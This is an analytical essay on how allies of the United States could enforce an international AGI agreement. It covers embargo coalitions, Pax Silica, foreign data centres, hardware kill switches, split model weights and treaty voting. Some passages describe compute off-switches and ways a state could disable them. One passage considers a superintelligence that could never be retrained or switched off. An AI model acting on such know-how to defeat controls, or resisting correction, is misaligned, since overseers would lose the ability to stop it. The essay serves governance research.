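Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. At the present growth rate, factories will add 230 units in the next year. If the suppliers sent half of those to China and none to the United States, China would have 125 units at the end of the year without making any more chips itself, while the United States would still have 72.

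But most of those chips come from Taiwan, which would be helping to arm the country that threatens to invade it if it supplied them to China. In 2025 Taiwan tightened its own controls on exports to Huawei and SMIC. Without Taiwan, the partners could offer China mostly memory, chipmaking machines and maintenance. South Korean HBM would help Chinese factories finish more AI processors quite soon. New EUV machines would help much later, since Chinese engineers would first have to learn to use them.

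Such sales would also break existing Dutch and American export controls, which the MATCH Act would tighten. A partner could more easily start by enforcing its own controls less strictly, allowing a few repairs or deliveries it would previously have blocked. This would put pressure on Washington, and the partner could stop if Washington made an offer.

Even a small step could provoke the United States. American leaders who feared losing the race might impose sanctions or withdraw military protection, and they would have a new argument for building AGI without unreliable allies. Preparing for such a step might also damage relations, because a country that had spent years building close ties with China would find it harder to convince Washington to share secret AI research.

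A partner would then depend on China for its AI. Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their models, but nothing obliges them to release those of a more dangerous one. European governments have also become more hostile to China. In October 2026 they authorised new trade measures against it, partly because of a trade deficit that The Straits Times puts at more than €360 billion for the year. An EU that was writing new laws to keep Chinese goods out would have trouble persuading Washington that it was about to side with China.

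Whether a partner would carry out the threat depends on how much worse it thinks Chinese dominance would be. Suppose a Dutch government gives American dominance a value of 20, Chinese dominance 10, and a balance between the two powers 60. Supplying China would lead to a balance with probability *b* and otherwise to Chinese dominance. It is worth doing if

60*b* + 10(1 – *b*) > 20

so *b* must be above 0.2. A South Korean or Japanese government might see Chinese dominance as a disaster and value it at –100. It would then need *b* to be above 0.75. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the countries is probably real. South Korea could help China soonest and would have much more to fear from a Chinese victory. The Netherlands could make the threat with less fear, but its new machines would take years to change the race.

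## Could the partners act together?

If the Dutch or South Korean government cut off the United States on its own, it would face all of the American retaliation. Several writers have therefore proposed that the partners pool their chokepoints and bargain as a group. These writers mostly want the partners to get guaranteed access to American AI models. That is a smaller aim than enforcing an AGI agreement, but it would require many of the same countries to stick together.

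### Pooled leverage or a $500 billion developer

The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 prompted a round of such proposals. In *The Economist*, Judith Dada listed what a coalition could combine: ASML's machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, chipmaking equipment from Japan, energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and talent and security expertise from Britain. Guy Ward-Jackson, writing as guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, builds on her list and thinks that each asset is fragile alone, but that a coalition holding all of them could bargain for access to frontier models and would cope better if Washington escalated.

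Europe 2031 similarly recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and use their joint leverage to get access or to demand safer models. Dada is one of its seven authors, so the two proposals are not independent.

Ward-Jackson was replying to Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026). Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, other countries need a frontier developer of their own. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion of that would buy roughly 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go on what he calls bribes, such as cheaper electricity, to keep the support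 of voters and host regions.

Leicht doubts that economic ties restrain the present US government, and he thinks chokepoints are normally of limited use. But he would use them for one purpose, which he calls a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the project, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asia had joined, memory. It would demand only that Washington let the sales continue, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the coalition. Leicht still calls this a highly risky bet.

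It looks even riskier given the members he expects. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might join, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea reliably would. The shield would then consist mostly of European lithography machines and optics, and losing those would take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, while Washington could stop the project's own chips at once.

Leicht does not expect anyone to build the project, because no finance ministry would pay for it. Ward-Jackson responds that the partners should try pooled leverage first. If it worked, they would save $500 billion, and if it failed, they could reuse what was left of the coalition for Leicht's project.

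The trial would cost more than Leicht suggests. According to Reed's (2026) summary of an interview with him, Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, two years of failed bargaining would add about $400 billion. If a coalition broke up in public, Washington would also expect the same next time, which would lower *p*, the leader's estimate of the chance of punishment.

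Unlike an embargo, a second frontier developer would protect the partners in a joint AGI project by reducing what the leader could gain from defecting. If the partners had a system nearly as good as the leader's, sole control of the project would no longer give the leader a decisive advantage. But they would need that system before the leader defected, and Leicht thinks deploying one would take about two years even if things went well. They would also be starting from far behind. The other six G7 countries together have about 7% as much AI compute as the United States, according to the figures in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier plan for a partnership of this kind. MacAskill's treaty would make building a rival system harder still, because members would need the project's permission to train frontier models outside it.

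### What each extra partner adds

Additional partners add little damage, because the scarcest input limits how many chips can be made. Suppose a South Korean embargo on memory would cut the leader's supply of AI processors to 15% of normal, and a Japanese embargo on photoresist would cut it to 10%. Both embargoes together would also cut it to 10%. Japan's embargo would therefore remove only 5 percentage points of normal supply if South Korea had already acted, compared with 90 if Japan acted alone.

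Japan could still matter a great deal to South Korea's threat, because it could stop Micron's Japanese factories from replacing the missing memory. The Netherlands could help later. South Korea would cause the memory shortage quickly, but Micron would need lithography machines to expand, so a Dutch ban would prolong the shortage past the point when Micron might otherwise have begun to relieve it.

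A larger coalition could also target the United States more precisely. RCR Wireless' *ASML's warning for Europe* argues that ASML does not give Europe control over where chips go. The Dutch can withhold ASML's machines from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, but they cannot make those factories cut off only American customers. If the Taiwanese and South Korean governments joined, they could stop chip shipments to the United States without disrupting supplies to other countries.

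The last benefit is that partners might share the retaliation. In the first worked example, punishing was worth 20 to a lone partner but lost it 35, including 20 from retaliation. If Washington spread the same retaliation over four partners, each would suffer 5, its total losses would fall to 20, and punishing would just break even. Washington could instead hit all four as hard as it would have hit one, but that would do roughly four times the harm to American importers and exporters. It could also concentrate its retaliation on whichever partner it thought would give in first.

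### Waiting for someone else

Because one partner's embargo can stop the supply chain, each partner would prefer that another impose it. All of them would benefit if the leader restored the agreement, but the country that imposed the embargo would suffer most of the harm.

Suppose one embargo is enough, punishment is worth an expected 100 to each partner whoever carries it out, and carrying it out costs 35. A single partner would do it and come out 65 ahead. Two or more might each wait for the others. If they cannot coordinate, each will be undecided when its expected loss from nobody acting equals the cost of acting. With four partners, and *a* as the chance that any one of them stays out, that means

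100*a*³ = 35

so *a* is about 0.70. The chance that all four stay out is *a*⁴, or about 0.25. By the same method, two partners would both stay out about 12% of the time. The leader's chance of being punished therefore falls from 100% with one capable partner to 88% with two and 75% with four. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

Real governments would talk, but much of the talk would be about who should act first, and each would have good arguments for choosing someone else. South Korea could cite the threat from North Korea, and the Netherlands could cite the damage a lithography ban would do in Asia. After a defection, the partners might not have time for this debate.

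### Holding four suppliers together

The partners could solve the waiting problem by agreeing to act only together, but any one of them could then stop the plan.

Suppose the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea agree on an embargo that needs all four. If each independently has a 0.8 probability of keeping to it, the probability that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In the first worked example, the leader kept the agreement only if it put the chance of punishment above 0.6, so these partners would fail to deter it even though each is fairly reliable.

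The partners could share the costs by compensating a member under attack, so that it was less tempted to leave. They could also sign a contract with a penalty for leaving, or design the embargo to work with fewer members. In the table, compensation raises each member's reliability to 0.9 and a contract raises it to 0.95, but these figures are also invented.

| Chance that each supplier holds firm | All four needed | Any three enough | Any two enough |
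|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (promises only) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 (shared compensation) | 0.66 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 0.95 (contract with a penalty) | 0.81 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Lowering the requirement from four members to three helps about as much as a very good contract, and it takes no effort to write down. But the table overstates the benefit because it assumes that one country's departure has no effect on the others. Suppose the four decide in turn, and after the first departure each member yet to decide stays with a probability of only 0.5. The chance that at least three stay then falls from 0.82 to 0.64.

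A common danger could make joint action more likely. If fear of American dominance led all four partners to hold firm or give in together, the plan that needs everyone would succeed 80% of the time instead of 41%.

The lower requirement also changes how much Washington must pay a member to leave. If all four are needed, a member that leaves gives up the 100 it expected from the embargo and saves 35, so Washington must offer it more than 65. If three are enough, the first member to leave saves 35 and loses nothing, because the others carry on without it, so it might leave without any offer. Each of the remaining three is then essential, and Washington must again offer more than 65 to get one of them to leave.

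A deposit would help with this. If each member deposited 40 and lost it by leaving, the first to leave would no longer profit, and the price of buying off an essential member would rise to 105. Leicht suggests something similar for his project, with members committing most of their money, talent and infrastructure so that a defector could not take them back. The partners would be wise not to hold the deposits in dollars, since Washington could freeze them.

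Compensation works best against concentrated retaliation. If Washington aimed harm of 80 at the Netherlands alone, the Dutch would face a total cost of 95 for a benefit of 100 and might well give in. If the members shared the harm equally, each would bear 20. But the fund could only replace money. If the United States threatened to withdraw its troops from South Korea, no payment from Berlin would make up for them.

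Even a price of 105 would be small for a leader expecting a prize of 500. Leicht imagines Washington offering a partner large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and names Britain as a possible taker. Such offers would be harder to believe after a defection, because the leader would have just broken its word. Britain already has some reason to doubt Washington's word. In the full interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht recalls that Washington brought food safety standards into talks on a US–UK technology deal in December 2025. To make its offer more believable, a leader could deliver chips or weapons in advance.

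The leading power could also buy off some partners years earlier, without anyone intending it. Leicht, like Davidson, proposes that countries host American data centres in return for access to AI models. This is probably sensible for each country, but every separate deal gives its government something to lose by joining an embargo.

### Export licences and companies

Even within the EU, governments would have to pool powers they now hold separately. Encompass' *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* points out that The Hague alone makes every decision to restrict ASML's exports and bears the retaliation. It proposes moving the decision to the EU to spread the burden. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) also calls for a common European export policy, as part of a plan to achieve "deterrence by interdependence" by 2035.

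Until then, the Dutch could not count on Germany to join an embargo unless the EU used the Anti-Coercion Instrument. European ministers stated their support for the Dutch over the MATCH Act, but that does not commit Germany to stopping Zeiss from shipping mirrors. Japan and South Korea would also have to act under their own laws.

Even if the partners acted together, the companies that sell the goods would still resist. The Dutch government worked more closely with ASML than most governments do with their exporters. Dylan reports that the government and ASML joined calls and negotiated with Washington together. They still fell out over sales to China, which accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024. An embargo on its best customers would give ASML a much stronger reason to resist.

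In his earlier essay, guywj observes that Western governments have no established way of getting successful companies to take part in economic conflict, while Beijing and even Washington have more practice. He also worries that if a country forced them to, founders would be less willing to start companies there. Compensation agreed between treasuries would therefore have to reach the companies. SK Hynix, for example, would want to know who would pay for its unsold memory, and who would buy its memory in five years if Nvidia had found another supplier.

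### Partners with different fears

Apart from Taiwan's processors, the goods that would run out soonest are South Korea's memory and Japan's photoresist, and these two countries have especially strong reasons to fear losing American protection. Germany and the Netherlands also rely on American forces, but Russia's army is farther away and they have more allies nearby. Norway and Canada are on Dada's list for their energy, which American chip production does not need. They could offer the leader sites for new data centres or help fund the coalition, but they could not block much of the chip supply.

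Leicht thinks these alignments could change faster than people expect, and gives Canada's worsening relations with the United States as an example. After another cutoff or two, governments that would refuse to join today might agree. The coalition would then have to admit them during a dispute, when their ties to the United States were already strained.

Some of the partners have also used chokepoints on each other. In 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresist. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023 and relations improved, but the dispute gives South Korea a recent reason not to base its security on Japanese promises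 about chemicals.

The partners are also competitors. Europe wants more advanced chipmaking of its own, but Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* notes that Taiwan and South Korea have little strategic interest in sharing the technology. If Europe offered South Korea a joint chip industry in return for its help, South Korea would have to train a competitor.

### Pax Silica

Most of the suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by Heidlage and Kolluru, reports that the Netherlands took part in the launch without signing, while Taiwan, the EU and Canada only observed. Sources told Heidlage and Kolluru that two founding members had asked to limit Taiwan's role.

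By October 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the United States, as Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists nearly all of them.

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed at the launch | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, Australia |
| Signed by the end of June 2026 | EU, Germany, Netherlands, Greece, Finland, Sweden, Norway, Israel, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, India, Philippines, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |
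| Takes part without signing | Taiwan |

Six of MacAskill's eight partners have therefore signed, including all four he chose for their place in the chip supply chain. Canada and New Zealand are not on Startmag's list, and France belongs only through the EU.

The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration have promised very little. In the text, published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), they "encourage efforts to partner" on chips, AI models, data centres, minerals and energy. They intend to cooperate on investment screening, recognise the importance of protecting sensitive technology together, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration has no voting rules, supply quotas or penalties. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other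 Occasions* describes it as a statement of serious intent rather than a treaty.

Individual members may later make more detailed commitments. The Philippines plans an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres, the first among the members. As of November, it expected to sign a further framework agreement before the end of 2026, according to Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

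Nothing in the declaration would stop Japan from withholding photoresist or the United States from withholding models. Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has presented signing as a way to "say no to weaponised dependency". Partners could remind him of that statement, but they could not enforce it.

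Washington wants a Pax Silica signature to commit countries to more. Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, relaying Reuters, describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI in June 2026. In the draft, officials call the Pax Silica signature a commitment and rule out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They seem to have had China's new AI organisation in mind, because Kazakhstan had joined both. Nobody outside the government knows whether Washington sent the letter. Brookings notes that the draft doesn't name China, so the same words could cover a coalition of American allies.

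European governments disagreed about what they would give up by joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. France and several others asked whether joining would limit their freedom over export controls, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The US had confirmed to the European Commission that the declaration was not legally binding. The Commission signed it for the EU on 25 June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

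That date matters for judging the chances of pooled leverage because the American order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was still in force and would remain so for another five days. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that a State Department representative defended the restrictions by saying that American technological dominance and protecting critical technology were compatible. Helberg did not respond to the newspaper's questions about Anthropic during a Pax Silica event that day. The EU had an unusually good reason to make its signature conditional on guaranteed access, but it does not seem to have got a guarantee. It may have hoped to get more by joining first.

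Brookings expects Washington to react even to a modest alliance of middle powers. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use its security ties to discourage members. Brookings therefore advises the allies to build up reserves and alternative suppliers, and not to treat what they supply as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. This advice is reasonable while Washington keeps its agreements. But if Washington defected, partners that had followed it would have no embargo plan ready, and would have to negotiate their contract and compensation while Washington was making offers to individual members.

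## Could the project give weaker members leverage in advance?

An embargo would come after a defection, when the partners might be divided and the leader might no longer need their goods. The partners could avoid part of this problem by asking for something before the project begins, such as data centres on their own soil or a way to switch off the leader's data centres. If the leader then broke the agreement, the partners would already control something it valued.

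In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) calls such an asset a hostage. He distinguishes credible threats, which rivals make to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, which partners make to protect a relationship they both want. Giving a hostage is a credible commitment, because the owner hands it over willingly to make a promise believable.

### Why anyone would give a hostage

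Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, considers a supplier who has to buy special equipment before knowing whether the customer will take the goods. This example uses his method with invented numbers. The equipment costs 15 and has no other use, and making the goods costs another 20. The customer finds out only later what the goods are worth to it, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

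Without a hostage, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, because the customer will cancel half the time. If the customer provides a hostage by depositing 15, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the price falls to 35. The customer then takes the goods whenever they are worth more than 20 to it. Its expected gain rises from 12.5 to 17, after subtracting the deposits it will sometimes lose.

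In a joint AGI project, the partners resemble the supplier. They would pay in and give up training their own frontier models, and they could recover little of this if the leader defected. A leader that offered no hostage would probably have to give them better terms, such as a larger share of the profits.

A hostage is useless if its owner does not value it or its holder will not harm it. Both problems arose in a case described by the economist David Friedman in *The Hostage Problem*. The English baron John Marshal gave his young son to King Stephen as a hostage and then broke his word. Marshal said he could father better sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. Stephen's reluctance was normal, since rulers often broke agreements but rarely executed hostages, according to *Hostages in the Middle Ages*.

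Williamson also warns that the holder may want the hostage too much and invent a breach to keep it. He advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one. By the same reasoning, a leader should prefer to let its partners switch off a data centre rather than take one. But switching off a data centre does not compensate the partners for anything they have lost.

### Half the data centres abroad

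MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, puts half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. Companies already build data centres abroad, so this safeguard needs no new technology. If the United States defected, it would lose the foreign half. At the current growth rate of the world's AI compute, that would set it back by about seven months. The delay could matter a great deal in a race with China, but much less once the United States had AGI.

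The leader could also use American compute outside the project. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. The project owns 40, half of them in the United States, and American companies run another 50 there. If the US government seized all the compute on its soil, it would have 70 units, while the partners would have the project's other 20. The treaty would forbid large training runs outside the project, but a government that had already broken the rest of the treaty would be very unlikely to obey that clause.

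A bigger project would give the partners more protection. If it owned 80 of the 100 units and American companies had only 10 outside it, the leader would end up with 50 units and the partners with 40. MacAskill wants the project to be big, with training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends spreading data centres across countries for a different kind of project, a private AGI company with shareholders worldwide. The US government would have less reason to confiscate the company's domestic assets if it knew it could not capture the foreign ones. If it broke its promises anyway, the host countries could seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort.

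A host could also seize the project's compute on its soil over an unrelated dispute, such as one about tariffs. If the foreign half of the compute were spread evenly over eight countries, each would have only about 6% of the project's total, so one unreliable host could not do much damage. But every extra site gives spies another place to try to steal the models.

### Kill switches

Under MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, including those in the United States. He does not say whether one government could use them alone. Bostrom suggests a way to require several governments to act together. Each country would regularly send the data centres messages signed with a secret key, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. If they needed messages from six of the eight partners, any three could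 stop them by withholding theirs.

The number of refusals required makes a large difference. Suppose the partners decide independently, and each has a 2% chance each year of refusing for a bad reason and a 70% chance of refusing after a real defection.

| Refusals needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | over 99% |
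| 3 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 6 | almost zero | 55% |

Three looks like a good compromise, though real partners might panic together or give in together. Staying silent would also be easier than an embargo, because the partners would lose no exports. But the United States could still retaliate, and the partners would lose any of their own AI services that ran on those machines.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip could enforce such a rule. Thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, would each control part of the chip's work.

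1. A block generates a random number that it will never use again.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to whoever authorises the chip's use, who signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance of computation.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

To use the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Several countries could share control of the signing key, so that no country could issue licences alone and a thief could not steal the key from any one of them.

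Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a private group with about $1 billion from unlocking chips in secret. He treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a harder case, and a defecting leader would be such a government. It would also have authority over the American companies that design the chips. The partners would at least have to inspect the designs and take apart samples of the finished chips, as Petrie recommends.

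Nobody makes such chips yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for the research, followed by about 4 years for the new chips to spread. If the research had begun when he published in April 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), some of the components are already common in ordinary computers, but researchers still have to adapt them to AI chips and protect them from tampering.

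Ansari argues that governments should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, even if it cannot prevent it, much as nuclear inspectors do. Detection works when the other side has time to respond, but partners who discovered that the leader had disabled its switches might have only weeks.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working for years with little or no protection of this kind. But if every new AI chip had a switch and compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips without one would make up only about 9% of the total after two years. American companies would also have to accept switches in the chips they bought for their own use, since a leader could otherwise take over those machines.

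A switch might slow chips by degrees instead of shutting them off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes this because a complete shutdown also interrupts other work on the same system. Partners could threaten a slowdown more credibly than a shutdown. They could cut the leader's computing speed by a fifth, ask for their access back, and cut further if they did not get it. Hospitals that used the same data centres could keep running throughout.

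### Splitting the model weights

A leader that kept its data centres running would still need the model. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum version of his plan, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing.

For example, suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The project picks a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. One member gets the line's height after one step (10), another its height after two (13) and a third its height after three (16). Any two of them can draw the line and see where it starts. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. To require six members, the project would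 use a curve that takes six points to determine.

Unlocking the model would take two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. The United States would therefore need five partners to unlock it, while six of the eight partners could do so without the United States. Combined with the data centres abroad, this rule could do more than either safeguard alone. If the United States defected, the partners could keep running the project's best model on their half of the machines, while the United States would have a locked copy. This would make it much harder for the United States to gain a decisive advantage.

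A computer has to unlock a model to run it, so a leader that seized a data centre while the model was running might not need anyone's permission to keep using it. To prevent this, the chips would have to hide the weights from whoever controlled the building. Some AI chips can already shield data from a data centre's operator, but a government with unlimited access to the hardware would be much harder to keep out. Petrie leaves it to future research to develop licences that work only for particular model weights.

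The leader could also train a replacement. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build its models, so many of the people who knew how to build them would be in the United States. Losing the weights might then set the leader back by months, or less if it had plenty of compute outside the project.

The partners could misuse their parts too. Any four founders could refuse to unlock a new model, leaving the others with only five of the six parts they needed. Four governments in an ordinary dispute could use this to demand more money or votes. Their leverage would depend on how often the project needed their parts. If it needed them every day, refusing would work like a kill switch, but if it needed them only once for each model, the four could not stop a model that had already been unlocked.

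### Voting to punish the leader

These physical safeguards matter more because the other members could not punish the leader by voting. In Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52%, so the other countries could not reach two-thirds even if they all voted together.

The United States, by contrast, would need only another 14.7% of the vote to approve a penalty against another member. It could get this from later investors, without votes from any of the eight partners. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, which would let any four of them block a penalty. His draft treaty omits this requirement.

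American control could be stronger than 52% suggests, because companies and individuals may buy equity but get no votes. The draft does not explain how to count their shares or unsold shares.

| Equity that counts towards the vote | American share |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52% |
| All except 23% bought by companies and individuals | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity, before anyone else invests | 77.6% |

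In the last two cases, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself. Under the draft treaty, it could then amend the treaty's terms, including any safeguard against its own defection. The partners would need the founders' rule in the treaty itself to prevent this.

The members could instead exclude an accused country from the vote. Without the United States, 48 percentage points would remain, and a penalty would need 32 of them. The eight partners have 15, so they would need another 17 from the later members. But the later members could have up to 33, so they could punish the United States without any of the eight. Requiring six of the eight to agree as well would prevent that.

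When European Union governments vote on suspending a member's rights, the accused member has no vote. But the others must first agree unanimously that it has committed a serious breach, and Hungary and Poland, both facing accusations, protected each other for years. If an AGI project also excludes the accused member from voting, it should probably not require the others to be unanimous.

The partners would have to get this rule before they signed, because amending the treaty is another major decision. Washington would worry about partners inventing a breach while it had no vote. It might be more willing to accept the rule if an independent panel first had to find a breach and the treaty limited the penalties.

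Some penalties need no vote. The treaty could release the other members from their obligations as soon as one government took sole control of a data centre. They could then stop paying, train their own frontier models and withhold the messages that kept American machines running. The present draft may forbid withholding those messages, because shutting down another member's data centres would presumably count as enforcement. A partner that did so without a vote could be breaking the treaty, which would give the leader an excuse for its own breach.

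### Chips in exchange for access

Tom Davidson's plan, in Forethought's newsletter, is meant to give the partners leverage without a joint project. They would keep supplying the United States with chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. Davidson wants the partners to be able to disable American data centres in case Washington cuts them off once it has superintelligence. He expects them to demand this only at a late stage, once governments understand what AGI means for them.

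He writes that allies could destroy the data centres as a kill switch, and mentions putting them somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. This would avoid the wait for new chips. But an attack on American soil could start a war with a nuclear power, so Washington would find it hard to believe that the Netherlands or Japan would go through with it. A threat to destroy a satellite with nobody on board would be a little more believable.

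A milder arrangement would deliver the chips in stages, each on condition that the partners still had access. Suppose the leader would gain 60 by cutting the partners off, and a contract promises it twelve monthly deliveries worth 10 each. If all the chips arrived at once, the leader would have no reason to keep its word. With monthly deliveries, it would lose more than it gained by cutting the partners off in the first five months. After the seventh delivery, only 50 would be left to come, so the leader would cut them off.

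Partners who foresaw this would not send the seventh delivery, which would weaken the leader's reason to behave in the earlier months. A contract with no end date solves that problem, because the leader always has more deliveries to lose. But a leader that expected an intelligence explosion would at some point stop valuing later deliveries, whatever the contract's terms.

Chipmakers already deliver a little at a time, so the partners would only have to make deliveries conditional on access. The partners would still be more exposed than the leader, because it could keep using every chip it had received, while they would have nothing once their access ended. They could reduce this imbalance by asking for something that lasts, such as a locked copy of each model that would open if the leader cut them off.

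Davidson's last resort is for the partners to demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, Washington would give up little, since it could still become very rich and defend itself. In the pessimistic case, the restriction would hold only if Americans could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. The United States would then have to give up political and military power to an AI permanently, which Davidson admits might seem insane. The partners would also have great difficulty checking that it had done so.

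### Why a leader might agree

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, argues that medieval rulers had a similar reason to strengthen people weaker than themselves. A ruler might promise to protect visiting merchants and then rob a few, because the rest would keep coming. Once the merchants had a guild that could make them all stay away, they could trust the promise. Rulers therefore encouraged guilds, and trade increased after merchants formed them. But those rulers expected to want merchants for many years, while a leader close to AGI might not expect to need its partners for long.

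MacAskill answers that the project would give the United States money, chips and talent. Money is the least persuasive of the three. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, of which the eight partners would pay 15%, or $150 billion. That is less than a quarter of what Brookings expected five American companies to invest in 2026. A government that expected a decisive advantage would not share it to save $150 billion.

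Secure supply is a better reason. The partners could promise the United States first place in the queue for advanced chips, and large advance orders could persuade TSMC and ASML to expand faster. This would be valuable while chips were scarce. But American companies already get most of the world's AI chips by paying for them, and the promise would matter less after AGI.

MacAskill thinks a joint project would also find it easier to recruit, both abroad and in the United States. Some of the best American researchers might not want to work for their own government, especially under strict security rules. This could be true of a few important people, but a leader whose AI could do their work would not need to persuade them to join.

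He also argues that an international project would make it harder for any one person or group to take too much power. Americans who fear what a future president might do with AGI have good reason to let foreign governments hold part of the key. The president who has to sign the treaty has less reason to do so, as do generals who would not want to rely on computers that three allies could stop during a war.

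MacAskill himself suspects that Washington would reject the kill switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's weaker version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The leader could not gain its partners' chips by force, but it would keep its own. If ownership followed equity, the eight partners could destroy 15% of the project's chips, which would set the leader back by less than two months at the present rate of growth.

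The partners would do best to ask for data centres and better voting rules while American leaders still saw AI as an ordinary technology. They could also ask American chip designers to start work on off-switches, but on Ansari's timeline those would not be widespread before late 2031.
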